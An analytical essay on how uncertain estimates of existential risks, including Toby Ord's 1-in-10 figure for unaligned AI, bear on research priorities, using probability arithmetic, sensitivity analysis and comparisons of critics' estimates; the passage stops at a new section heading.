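# How uncertainty about the largest existential risks should guide research priorities

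## The claim and the estimates it rests on

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a dystopia that nobody can undo. A small research field studies possible causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Its researchers and funders rely on probability estimates to decide how much effort each deserves, but the estimates are shaky. Most of the dangers have no track record from which to calculate a probability, and published figures for them differ by factors of ten or more.

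The best-known estimates of existential risk come from *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford. Ord argues on page 168 that because the estimated total depends mostly on a few risks that are among the least understood, getting better estimates of them becomes "a key priority". It is not obvious that this conclusion follows, natural as it is, and the question matters to anyone dividing a research budget.

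### What the numbers measure

The size of an existential risk is the probability that a given source causes an existential catastrophe within a given period. Total existential risk is the probability of at least one existential catastrophe in that period, from any source.

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates a catastrophe to the point of no return. With an asteroid, that is the last moment when a deflection programme or a food stockpile could still have worked, even if the asteroid arrives much later. With climate change, the gap between the point of no return and the resulting harm could be centuries. An estimate for "the next hundred years" therefore covers catastrophes that become unavoidable in that time, including some in which the deaths come afterwards.

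People who compare existential risks usually compare only their probabilities, because the stakes are about equal. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both fall so far short of a future in which humanity fulfils its potential that the difference between them hardly matters. If, for illustration, a flourishing future is worth a million, extinction zero, and permanent collapse somewhere between minus ten and ten, then either catastrophe would lose about a million. On Ord's probability estimates, eliminating the risk from AI would therefore be worth about 100,000 times as much as eliminating the risk from asteroids.

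The shortcut has two exceptions. First, a catastrophe could create suffering on an astronomical scale as well as destroy humanity's potential, and the worst version of that would be far worse than extinction. Second, some dangers could also bring benefits. AI, for example, adds to the total risk but could also help humanity realise its potential, and a ranking by risk alone leaves out that benefit. Ord notes this second problem himself.

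### Ord's table

These are Ord's best guesses for the next hundred years, in ascending order, with percentages added. "Anthropogenic" means caused by humans.

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
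| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| **Total existential risk** | **1 in 6** | **17%** |

The total is lower than the sum of the rows partly because a century with two catastrophes counts only once. "Other anthropogenic risks" includes dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, radical scientific experiments and aliens, though the label doesn't quite fit the last of these.

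Ord allowed for humanity's response when he made these guesses. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total at about 1 in 3 if people carried on mostly ignoring the dangers. He also said he did not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to accept his numbers. He gave them because it seemed to him almost irresponsible to write a whole book calling the risks "serious" and "severe" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten.

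Ord's caption says that the figures show the right order of magnitude, but warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A reader replying to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post about the table, pointed out that a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. The caption's warning therefore adds little to its claim about the order of magnitude. For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%. The post itself argues that even a factor of 3 implies surprising confidence for such a subject.

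It is also unclear which risks the largest entry, 1 in 10, covers. Ord's chapter concentrates on an AI system that seizes control of the future, but it also mentions a slow slide into AI-controlled societies and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. He may have meant the 1 in 10 to cover all of these. He may have thought the other two negligible, though they would have to be very small to be left out of a table that includes a one-in-a-billion risk. Or he may have left them without a number. The forum post raises all three readings but cannot establish which is correct.

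In February 2024 Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, went back over four of the entries and declined to give new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, mostly to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". He did give directions:

- Climate risk is down. Emissions are running well below the worst pathway that scientists had modelled, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
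- Nuclear risk is up, with war in Ukraine, the last US–Russian arms treaty near its end, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace.
- Pandemics are mixed. Covid exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines arrived within a year, when the previous record was ten.
- AI is mixed too. Ord counted the race between the largest technology companies as bad, the new attention from governments as good, and the shift to language models as some of each.

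In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems capable of taking over the world if they wanted to. That date bears on his 2020 risk estimate of 1 in 10, which combined a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. An even chance of transformative AI by 2038 suggests that the first factor has risen, though the two definitions don't match exactly. If it rose to 100% and the second stayed at 20%, the estimate would go from 10% to 20%, still within the factor of three he originally allowed.

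### The inference on page 168

Ord's reasoning breaks into four steps:

1. Existential risks differ enormously in size.
2. So the estimated total is very sensitive to the estimates for the top few.
3. Those few are among the least well understood.
4. So better understanding and better estimates of them are a key priority.

The first step is hard to deny on his own figures, which put the risk from AI eight orders of magnitude above the risk from stellar explosions. He concluded from this gap that most of the world's efforts should go to anthropogenic risks, as he told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*. But the figures are estimates, and the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Correcting for that tests whether the gap is as wide as it looks.

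Step two is arithmetic, and adding the risks up tests it.

There is considerable support for the third step. Astronomers can calculate that an asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century in 1.5 million, and because they have tracked the nearby ones, they can put the chance for this century at least a hundred times lower. For natural risks as a whole, we can use the survival record of *Homo sapiens*, which spans some 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower. Nobody can run that calculation for a technology that does not exist yet, and estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. Superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) and other experts put AI-caused extinction by 2100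 at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), while Ord puts a somewhat broader event at 10%. Testing this step requires asking how poorly each risk is understood and what single number should represent a wide range of opinion.

The fourth step requires a decision that a better estimate might change, and the other three steps don't supply one. Suppose a funder would put most of her money into AI safety if the risk were 3% and would do exactly the same if it were 30%. The total risk differs greatly between those two cases, but she gains nothing by paying to find out which is true. Ord's rule for splitting the world's effort in proportion to each risk's share of the total could fill this gap, since under that rule any change in an estimate moves money. The fourth step therefore depends on whether further study is worth its cost and whether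 the rule for dividing effort is sound. A harder problem is that no affordable amount of study may make the probabilities trustworthy.

### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

The term "heavy-tailed" often comes up in discussions of these numbers. Loosely, a distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are common enough to make up much of its average or sum. Strictly, it is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the chance that a quantity X exceeds x, falls more slowly than any exponential as x increases. This means that for every positive λ, however small, the product e^(λx) · P(X > x) has no upper limit as x increases. People use the term for three different things, only one of which comes close to fitting the strict definition.

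The largest of the eleven entries in Ord's table is greater than the other ten combined. The table is therefore heavy-tailed in the loose sense, which is the sense the inference on page 168 relies on. This describes how the estimates vary across different dangers and doesn't show how sure anyone is of each one.

Suppose someone thinks the existential risk from some technology is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Her middle value is 1 in 1,000, but her average is about 3.4%, some 34 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the highest possibility. Her distribution resembles a heavy-tailed one but does not meet the strict definition, because a probability cannot exceed 1. This cap means that a possibility to which she gives 1% credence can add at most one percentage point to her average, whereas with a true heavy tail, ever more remote possibilities can keep adding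 to the average, in some cases without limit. Her uncertainty is best drawn on a logarithmic scale because it is skewed over orders of magnitude, but it should not be called heavy-tailed.

Events within one hazard vary widely in severity. Most epidemics kill few people, but the influenza of 1918 killed 3–6% of everyone alive. Wars and impacts from space follow a similar pattern. Comets hit the Earth about a hundred times less often than asteroids do, but a larger share of comets are big, and at ten kilometres across the two are about equally likely to hit. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, but nearly every recorded event falls so far below that limit that a heavy-tailed curve can still describe the record. This does not mean that the same curve holds all the way up to extinction.

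Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A heavy tail in war deaths bears on how large the estimate for nuclear war should be, but it gives no reason to think that the estimate for AI is much larger than the one for volcanoes, or that anyone's uncertainty about AI is especially wide.

### Research on size and research on reduction

"Research on existential risk" covers both estimating how large a risk is and reducing it, and the two compete for the same money. Ord made a similar distinction in his 2024 talk when he explained why climate risk had fallen. Emissions came in below the worst pathway partly because people acted, which lowered the risk. The range for warming also narrowed as scientists learned more, which showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along.

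Progress in estimating a risk can run well ahead of progress in reducing it. Astronomers believe they have found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, but none of the deflection methods Ord examined would work on an asteroid that large. Some work helps with both. A telescope that could spot a large comet early would improve the estimate and give people more time to prepare.

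On page 168, Ord asks for "better understanding and estimates", treating two goals as one. A better understanding of how AI systems go wrong might help engineers prevent failures even if it didn't change anyone's probability estimate. The case for seeking that kind of understanding can therefore be strong even if the case for refining the estimate is weak.

*A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a red-teaming exercise, objects that the book never says how to split resources between investigating the risks and reducing them directly. The critics wanted an explicit calculation of the value of the information that investigation would produce. They found one relevant passage, in which Ord advises people who act long before a threat to favour building knowledge and capacity over direct work, but it contains no figures. Ord presumably thought that researching and writing the book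 did more good than spending the same years working directly on some particular risk, and the critics asked how he had reached that conclusion.

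## Why a few large risks settle the total

In his second step, Ord infers from the huge differences between existential risks that the total risk depends on the largest few. This is arithmetic, so anyone with his table can check it. The inference mostly holds, but only under an assumption about the kind of mistakes people make when they estimate risks.

### The formula for the total

Humanity gets through the century only if it gets through every danger in the table. Write p_i for the probability that danger i causes an existential catastrophe, so that the chance of escaping it is 1 − p_i. If the dangers are independent, meaning that one of them striking makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the separate chances. The total risk P is whatever remains:

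P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies the same formula to global catastrophic risks (GCRs), a broader category that includes disasters from which civilisation might recover. Barrett draws the formula as a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. Asteroids, comets and nuclear war feed into an "OR" gate because any one of them is enough to cause a global catastrophe.

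Ord's estimates put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.9, from engineered pandemics at 0.967, and from stellar explosions, the smallest of the eleven risks, at 0.999999999. Multiplying all eleven chances gives 0.822, so the total risk is about 17.8%. Adding the eleven risks gives 19.0%, because it counts centuries with more than one catastrophe more than once. Ord's published total of 1 in 6, or 16.7%, is a little below both figures, and rounding is enough to explain the difference.

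### Changing one estimate at a time

If Ord's figure for AI is ten times too high and the risk is really 1%, the total falls from 17.8% to 9.6%. If his figure is three times too low and the risk is 30%, the total rises to 36%. Similar errors in the smaller risks change the total much less. If nuclear war is ten times as dangerous as he thinks, at 1% instead of 0.1%, the total rises from 17.8% to only 18.6%. If asteroids and comets are a hundred times as dangerous, it rises by 0.008 percentage points.

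You might conclude that the formula gives large risks more weight, but it hardly does. The derivative of the total with respect to any one risk is

∂P/∂p_i = ∏(1 − p_j) over all j other than i = (1 − P)/(1 − p_i),

which is just the chance of escaping everything else. An extra percentage point of asteroid risk only makes a difference in centuries that no other catastrophe would have ruined anyway. The derivative is 0.91 for AI and 0.82 for nuclear war, with every other entry in between or a hair below. So an error of one percentage point matters about equally wherever in the table it occurs.

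A one-point reduction is worth nearly the same for every risk only when the risks are modest. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with enormous risks, in which humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance by 5 percentage points, to 9%, improves humanity's chance of surviving both more than raising the second by 40 points, to 80%, because 9% of 40% is 3.6% and 4% of 80% is only 3.2%. People don't find this intuitive. When participants in an experiment divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, they gave too little to the ones humanity was least likely to survive. With the smaller risks in Ord's table, the same effect makes reducing AI risk by one point worth only 11% more than reducing nuclear risk by one point.

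The large entries dominate because larger estimates tend to have larger errors. An estimate of one in a million for the asteroid risk could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten thousand to be off by a whole percentage point. If the AI estimate of one in ten is too low by a factor of three, it is off by twenty percentage points. Ord also treats errors as proportional to the estimate, since his caption allows a factor of three either way on every row.

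Elasticity is the right measure for proportional errors. It is the percentage change in the total when one entry changes by 1% of its own value, as when AI goes from 10% to 10.1%. It equals the derivative multiplied by p_i/P.

| Entry | Ord's estimate | Derivative | Elasticity | Estimate needed to raise the total by one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 11.1% (1.1 times as high) |
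| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.85 | 0.16 | 4.5% (1.4 times) |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 2% | 0.84 | 0.09 | 3.2% (1.6 times) |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.82 | 0.005 | 1.3% (13 times) |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 0.0001% | 0.82 | 0.000005 | 1.2% (12,000 times) |

The total's derivatives with respect to the individual risks barely differ, so adding one percentage point to any of them raises the total by about the same amount. The elasticities span five orders of magnitude, which means that the same proportional increase adds far more to the total when the risk is large. The nuclear war estimate would have to rise from 0.1% to about 22% to add as much to the total as tripling the AI estimate does.

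### Which entries make the total uncertain

Changing one number at a time leaves out how uncertain each number is and what happens when several are wrong together. A simulation accounts for both. It draws a value for each risk from a range of possible values, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals measures how uncertain the total is. Barrett runs 10,000 rounds of such a simulation for asteroids, comets and nuclear war.

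Statisticians divide up that spread with variance-based sensitivity indices, also known as Sobol' indices after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. To get the index for AI, hold the AI risk at one value and average the total over all the draws for the other risks. Then do this again for many other values of the AI risk. The variance of those averages, divided by the variance of the total, is the first-order index:

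S_i = Var(E[P | p_i]) / Var(P)

The first-order index is the proportion of the variance that would disappear, on average, if somebody discovered the true value of p_i. The total-effect index adds the variance that p_i produces jointly with other risks. If the two indices are close, interactions between the estimates don't matter much.

If the errors are independent, you can calculate S_i without the simulation because the formula for the total is simple. Let v_i be the variance of p_i divided by the square of the average of 1 − p_i. Then S_i = v_i / (∏(1 + v_j) − 1).

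Suppose each risk in Ord's table is equally likely to be a third of his estimate, equal to it, or three times as large. AI then accounts for 82% of the variance in the total. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen anthropogenic risks account for 7% each, other anthropogenic risks for about 3%, and nuclear war for 0.006%. Interactions between risks account for about 0.3%.

The shares of variance are far more lopsided than the elasticities because they depend on the squares of the elasticities. AI's elasticity is about 110 times that of nuclear war, but its share of the variance is more than 13,000 times as large. If every estimate really were uncertain by the same factor, almost all the uncertainty about the total would come from AI. Whether that uncertainty is worth reducing depends on what people would do differently afterwards.

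### The single big jump

The principle of the single big jump, a well-known result in probability theory, sounds like a general proof of Ord's step. Under this principle, when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities, such as insurance claims, is very large, it is usually because one of its parts is very large.

Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, studies the simplest case, in which two independent quantities with the same distribution add up to d, and asks what share of d comes from the first as d grows. With many heavy-tailed distributions, the share tends towards either nothing or everything, with equal probability. With many light-tailed distributions, it tends towards a half. The exponential distribution is on the border between the two, and every split is equally likely. This border does not quite match the definition of a heavy tail, and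 Lehtomaa constructs a light-tailed distribution for which one quantity still makes up nearly all of a large total. The result depends on whether the logarithm of the density eventually curves upwards or downwards.

*On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (Foss and Richards, 2008) distinguishes two ways a sum of two quantities can exceed some high level x. Either at least one of them exceeds x on its own, or neither does but their sum does. For subexponential distributions, a large class of heavy-tailed ones, the probability of the second case becomes negligible compared with the first as x grows. So does the probability that both quantities exceed x at once, provided they are independent. The probability that the sum exceeds x therefore approaches twice the probability that a single quantity does. This approximation fails if the two quantities are always equal,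 because then whenever one exceeds x, the other does too.

None of this transfers neatly to existential risks, because the theorems require quantities with no upper limit and describe what happens as the sum goes to infinity, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose two independent risks are each equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The total is 10% or more in five cases out of nine, and in four of those five only one risk is at its highest value, which looks like a single big jump. But the total exceeds 15% only when both risks are at 10%, since one at 10% and the other at 0.1% add up to at most 10.1%. This is the opposite of what the principle predicts.

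The theorem is also about random draws, while Ord's table is a fixed list of best guesses. The principle helps illustrate how one large entry can outweigh the others, but only the numbers in the table can justify Ord's step.

### Room for error

An estimate of 10% can be too low by at most a factor of ten, but it can be too high by any factor. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes more generally that the true risk could be orders of magnitude lower than Ord's larger estimates, but not a hundred times higher.

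In percentage points, the lopsidedness goes the other way. If the AI risk were zero, the total would drop by 9 points, to 8.7%. If it were 100%, the total would rise by 82 points. So disagreement among people who all think the AI risk is small barely affects the total, even when their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of 1% and one in a million differ by a factor of ten thousand, but with the rest of Ord's table unchanged, they give totals of 9.6% and 8.7%.

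The low estimate also changes which entry matters most. With AI at 1%, its elasticity falls from 0.51 to 0.09. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks rise to 0.32 each and "other anthropogenic risks" to 0.19, which puts AI fourth. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI but keeps Ord's other figures has no reason to think their total depends mostly on AI. How sensitive the total is to the AI estimate depends on that estimate, which is the number people disagree about most.

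Small entries can matter too, if people are unsure enough about them. In the earlier illustration, every entry could be off by a factor of three. Suppose nuclear war could instead be off by a factor of a hundred, and is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. Its middle value is still Ord's, but its share of the variance rises from 0.006% to about 10%, because there is now a one-in-three chance that nuclear war is as dangerous as Ord thinks AI is. That puts it ahead of engineered pandemics, while AI's share drops to 74%. A list of the largest point estimates is therefore a poor guide to which risks make the total uncertain, unless the ranges around the estimates are about equally wide.

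### Risks that are not independent

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, which they surely are not. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. He checks how much this matters by comparing the results when the risks are assumed to be independent, fully correlated, and fully anticorrelated.

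If the risks in Ord's table were fully correlated, the smaller ones would strike only in centuries when the largest one did, so the total would be just the 10% for AI. If they were fully anticorrelated, no two would ever strike in the same century, and the total would be the plain sum, 19.0%. Every possible pattern of dependence gives a total between those two, as long as the individual estimates are right. Independence gives 17.8%, near the top of that range. Ord's own total of 1 in 6 is slightly lower, which fits his expectation of some positive correlation, though so small a gap is weak evidence. If anything, positive correlation strengthens his second step, because with full correlation the total depends only on the AI estimate.

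That check takes the entries as given. Dependence between risks distorts the total more when it raises the chance of a catastrophe that the entries leave out. The forum reference entry *compound existential risk* defines its subject as a risk arising from two or more distinct events. Its example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway that was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. It isn't clear which row of a table such an accident belongs in.

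Ord doubts that double catastrophes add much. He pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that two independent events with a probability of 1 in 100 each coincide only once in 10,000 times. The combination matters only if one event greatly raises the chance of the other, and that chance is already large. Suppose extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten. That risk is 1 in 10,000, so the extra danger is less than 0.005 percentage points. But suppose the ordinary strain that climate change puts on governments makes AI and engineered pandemics a tenth more dangerous. Removing that strain would then cut the total by about one percentage point, far more than removing the 0.1% that Ord gives climate change in the table. He offered this as a rough possibility, and acknowledged that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential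 Risk in Cambridge think climate change matters much more than he does, largely for reasons of this kind.

Ord calls something that makes other catastrophes more likely a risk factor, and his main example is war between great powers. He guessed that if such a war were certain not to happen this century, about a tenth of the total risk, or roughly 1 in 60, would disappear. That is about twenty times the reduction from removing the nuclear war row from his table, which lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though great-power war has no row of its own. The table divides the total by final cause, but it could be divided in other ways. Risk factors overlap, so eliminating one reduces how much eliminating another would help, and their contributions need not add up to the total.

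Errors in the estimates can be correlated even if the catastrophes themselves are not. If Ord is too gloomy by temperament, or too trusting of humanity's ability to respond, he is probably wrong in the same direction on many of his estimates. If all his figures are too high or all are too low by a factor of three, the total ranges from 6% to 47%. If only the AI figure is off by that much, the total ranges from 12% to 36%. The most useful thing to learn might therefore be how far to trust the forecaster. A shared error also leaves no unique way to divide the variance among individual risks, so a figure such as "82% from AI" loses its plain meaning.

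### Where one risk ends and another begins

The choice of categories can change which risk is the largest. Suppose the 10% for AI is made up of five independent dangers of equal size, such as systems that pursue goals of their own, catastrophic mistakes, and deliberate misuse. Each would then be about 2.1%. The total would still be 17.8%, because splitting a row this way doesn't change the product of the survival chances. But engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, at 3.3% each, would be the largest risks in the table, and no single kind of AI danger would have an elasticity above 0.1.

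Ord's table also groups some risks together. His 2% estimate for "other anthropogenic risks" covers five sources, including dystopias and nanotechnology, an average of about 0.4% each. According to the forum post on his estimates, he must therefore consider at least some of the five much more dangerous than nuclear war or climate change, though none has its own row. "Unforeseen anthropogenic risks", which nobody can specify, ties for the second-highest estimate in the table.

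Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, group the dangers differently, under environmental change, technology disasters, large-scale violence and natural disasters. This would split engineered pandemics, with laboratory accidents under technology and biological warfare under violence. The grouping is practical because the same measures often work on every risk in a category. Arms control, for instance, can apply to several kinds of weapon. Baum and Barrett add that when one measure reduces two risks, it matters less which is larger. But they also note that a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe or help to prevent others, so whether launching it would raise or lower the total risk depends heavily on the size of every risk involved.

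Leaving out a large risk can change what a funder should buy. Barrett compares a $7.5 billion programme for tracking and deflecting asteroids with a $1.8 trillion food stockpile that could feed everyone for a year, using inputs meant only as an illustration. If the analysis covers just asteroids and comets, the tracking programme removes about twenty times as much risk per dollar as the stockpile. Nuclear war is by far the largest risk in his model, and the stockpile would help people survive it. When the analysis also includes nuclear war, the stockpile removes two and a half times as much risk per dollar as the tracking programme, even though the estimates for asteroids and comets are unchanged.

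## How uncertain the estimates for each risk are

According to Ord's third step, the risks that dominate the total are among the least understood. A risk can be poorly understood because there is little evidence about it, because people who know the evidence disagree, or both. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. In 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, the number came at least partly from somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an argument.

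### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Researchers can estimate the yearly probability of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions from the geological record. If the record contains N events of a given size in T years, a first estimate is N/T. Astronomers can check the asteroid estimate with telescopes, but volcanologists have no comparable check, and they don't all interpret the geological record the same way. Beard and colleagues note that people who study existential risk often cite R. W. Decker's estimate for supervolcanic eruptions, which is higher than most others and which many volcanologists consider pessimistic.

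Counting past events can mislead when the record is short. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, the chance of no impact in a century is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%. Someone who had records only from a century without an impact would probably underestimate the danger. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed would help.

Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit on the total risk from natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of. If that total had been constant at more than about 0.15% per century, humanity would have had less than a 5% chance of surviving to the present. Ord's estimates for natural risks add up to about 0.02% per century, which would have given humanity roughly a two in three chance of lasting this long. The survival record is therefore consistent with his estimates, but it is equally consistent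 with much smaller ones.

This ceiling may be too low because of an effect called the anthropic shadow. If humanity had died out, nobody would be around to study the record, so any observer would find a record of survival, however dangerous the past was. Researchers dispute how much this weakens the ceiling, and Beard and colleagues say most estimates ignore the problem. But if the ceiling is even roughly right, natural risk is less than a sixtieth of the risk Ord assigns to AI.

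### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in which only one side had them, so researchers have tried to estimate the probability of a nuclear war from more common events. Martin Hellman started with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 and multiplied the probabilities of four steps leading from it to war. Beard and colleagues complain that he openly picked his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. Barrett and two co-authors used a fault tree to estimate the risk of an inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. A later tree covered all the important scenarios between all the relevant states but included no estimate of the total probability.

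You could also start from the sizes of past wars. The usual assumption is a power law, under which the chance that a war kills more than x people is

P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−α),

where x₀ is the smallest war counted and α controls how quickly bigger wars become rarer. If α is 1, a war ten times as deadly is ten times as rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that a war killing at least 10 million people happens once a century. A war killing all 8 billion people alive would be 800 times as deadly. If the power-law exponent α is 1, the probability of such a war is about 1 in 800 per century. If α is 0.5, it is 1 in 28, and if α is 1.5, it is 1 in 23,000. A modest disagreement about the exponent therefore changes the estimated probability by a factor of 800, and the very large wars that would best determine the exponent are the rarest in history. The curve also may not hold all the way up to extinction,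 since survivors may live on remote islands or in countries that stayed out of the war.

Estimates of nuclear risk are weakest on the step from war to extinction. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, part of which Hadshar wrote up, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 4% for the chance that nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and 0.074% for the chance that they cause extinction by then. The ratio of these medians suggests that roughly one such catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, though it is only a rough guide to what any one person believed. The experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times as high.

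### Pandemics

For epidemics, a risk estimate can depend more on the curve chosen to model deaths than on the data. Beard and colleagues cite Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that deaths from biological warfare and terrorism follow a power law, and G. Bagus, who assumed that deaths from influenza pandemics follow an exponential curve.

Suppose that outbreaks killing at least a million people occur ten times a century and outbreaks killing at least 10 million occur once. A power law through those two points has an α of 1 and gives an outbreak that kills 8 billion people a 1 in 800 chance per century. An exponential curve fits the same two points equally well, but gives that outbreak a probability with more than 800 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

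Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim's argument that history may understate the risk of even natural pandemics, because people now travel more, live in megacities and keep animals in factory farms. Manheim also asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many at first rejected the idea. When he pressed them for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and had them imagine what such a disease would have to be like, all but one stopped calling it impossible. They still didn't want him to quote them, because they thought that even discussing such an event could damage their reputations.

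For engineered pandemics, past deaths are even weaker evidence, since they come from natural diseases and comparatively crude weapons. Estimates differ widely even for one narrow part of the problem that seems easier to estimate. Some laboratories make influenza viruses more transmissible in order to study them, and a pandemic could follow if a worker became infected and biosecurity then failed. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated both probabilities from laboratory records and multiplied them. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who works on such viruses, used the same simple model, and his answer differed from theirs by more than seven orders of magnitude.

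Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, and James Fodor, one of his critics, thinks it is about 10,000 times too high. Fodor multiplies five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

1. A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible: 1%.
2. Making it becomes feasible within a century: 10%.
3. Somebody makes and releases it: 20%.
4. Public health measures fail in every major country: 10%.
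5. Nobody develops a treatment or vaccine in time: 10%.

The product is 2 in a million. Fodor first doubts that such a pathogen can exist. To leave only 7,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. Ebola, about the deadliest disease that spreads easily between people, kills around 90% of those it infects. A disease that kills so reliably would probably make people ill quickly, which would make it easier to contain. It would also be hard to engineer, because improving one trait of a pathogen tends to worsen another. When Fouchier adapted a bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets, none of the ferrets that caught it that way died. Fodor adds that the makers would have to test their pathogen on large numbers of people without anyone noticing.

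These are good reasons to doubt 1 in 30, but they support 2 in a million less well, because that estimate depends so much on the 1% in the first step, and Fodor himself says nobody knows the ultimate limits of biology. Raising that step to 50% and leaving the others alone gives 0.01%, which is also the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens. The last two steps are also likely to fail together if the attacker designed the pathogen to defeat countermeasures. Fodor estimates extinction only, while Ord also counts a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Fodor thinks such a collapse unlikely, since societies in Mesoamerica survived losses of up to 90% in the sixteenth century, but those societies were part of a wider world that had not collapsed.

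### Artificial intelligence

No AI catastrophe has come close to an existential scale. Roman Yampolskiy looked for a pattern in past AI failures, but according to Beard and colleagues he did not derive a probability from it. The remaining evidence consists of arguments about how advanced systems would behave, observations of existing systems, and surveys of people's views on both.

Fodor puts the risk from AI over the next century at 0.05%, while Ord puts it at 10%. Hadshar lists several estimates in between, including 5% by 2070 from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 1.9% by 2100 from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 5% by 2100 from a survey published in 2008, well before the current generation of AI.

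Fodor gets his figure by assigning a 50% chance that AI will outperform people at essentially everything within a century. He then assigns a 10% chance each to this AI gaining the power to dominate humanity, having a reason to do so, and keeping control permanently or causing extinction. He thinks Ord overrates intelligence. Stalin and Hitler were not the cleverest people of their time, and they rose by taking over existing organisations and winning people's loyalty, which might be hard for a machine without a body. Fodor also doubts that AI would have a fixed goal to maximise, because people often settle for good enough outcomes and their aims change.

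Part of this argument is now outdated. Fodor listed what he saw as deep limits of the AI methods of the time, such as handling only single tasks and needing a clear score. A reader disputed the list immediately, and added in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had settled the point about scores. But even if advanced AI were certain to be developed, Fodor's estimate would only double, to 0.1%, so his disagreement with Ord must be about the other three steps.

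The same reader had a stronger reply to those. Fodor may be right that intelligence alone doesn't bring power, but future AI may have more than people do of whatever quality does. The reader then put new numbers into Fodor's steps and got about 1%, largely because they doubted that any single system would get far enough ahead of the rest. When they allowed for many systems acting together, which merged the steps about power and motive into one, they got 8%. Changing the steps had moved the reader's estimate from well below Ord's to just under it, though their views were the same.

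I would not conclude from this exchange that Ord is right.

Both of the reader's figures come from a single comment, and they differ mainly because the comment divides up the problem differently for each. Any estimate that multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, including Fodor's, has the weakness that its result depends on how the problem is divided.

### The tournament of 2022

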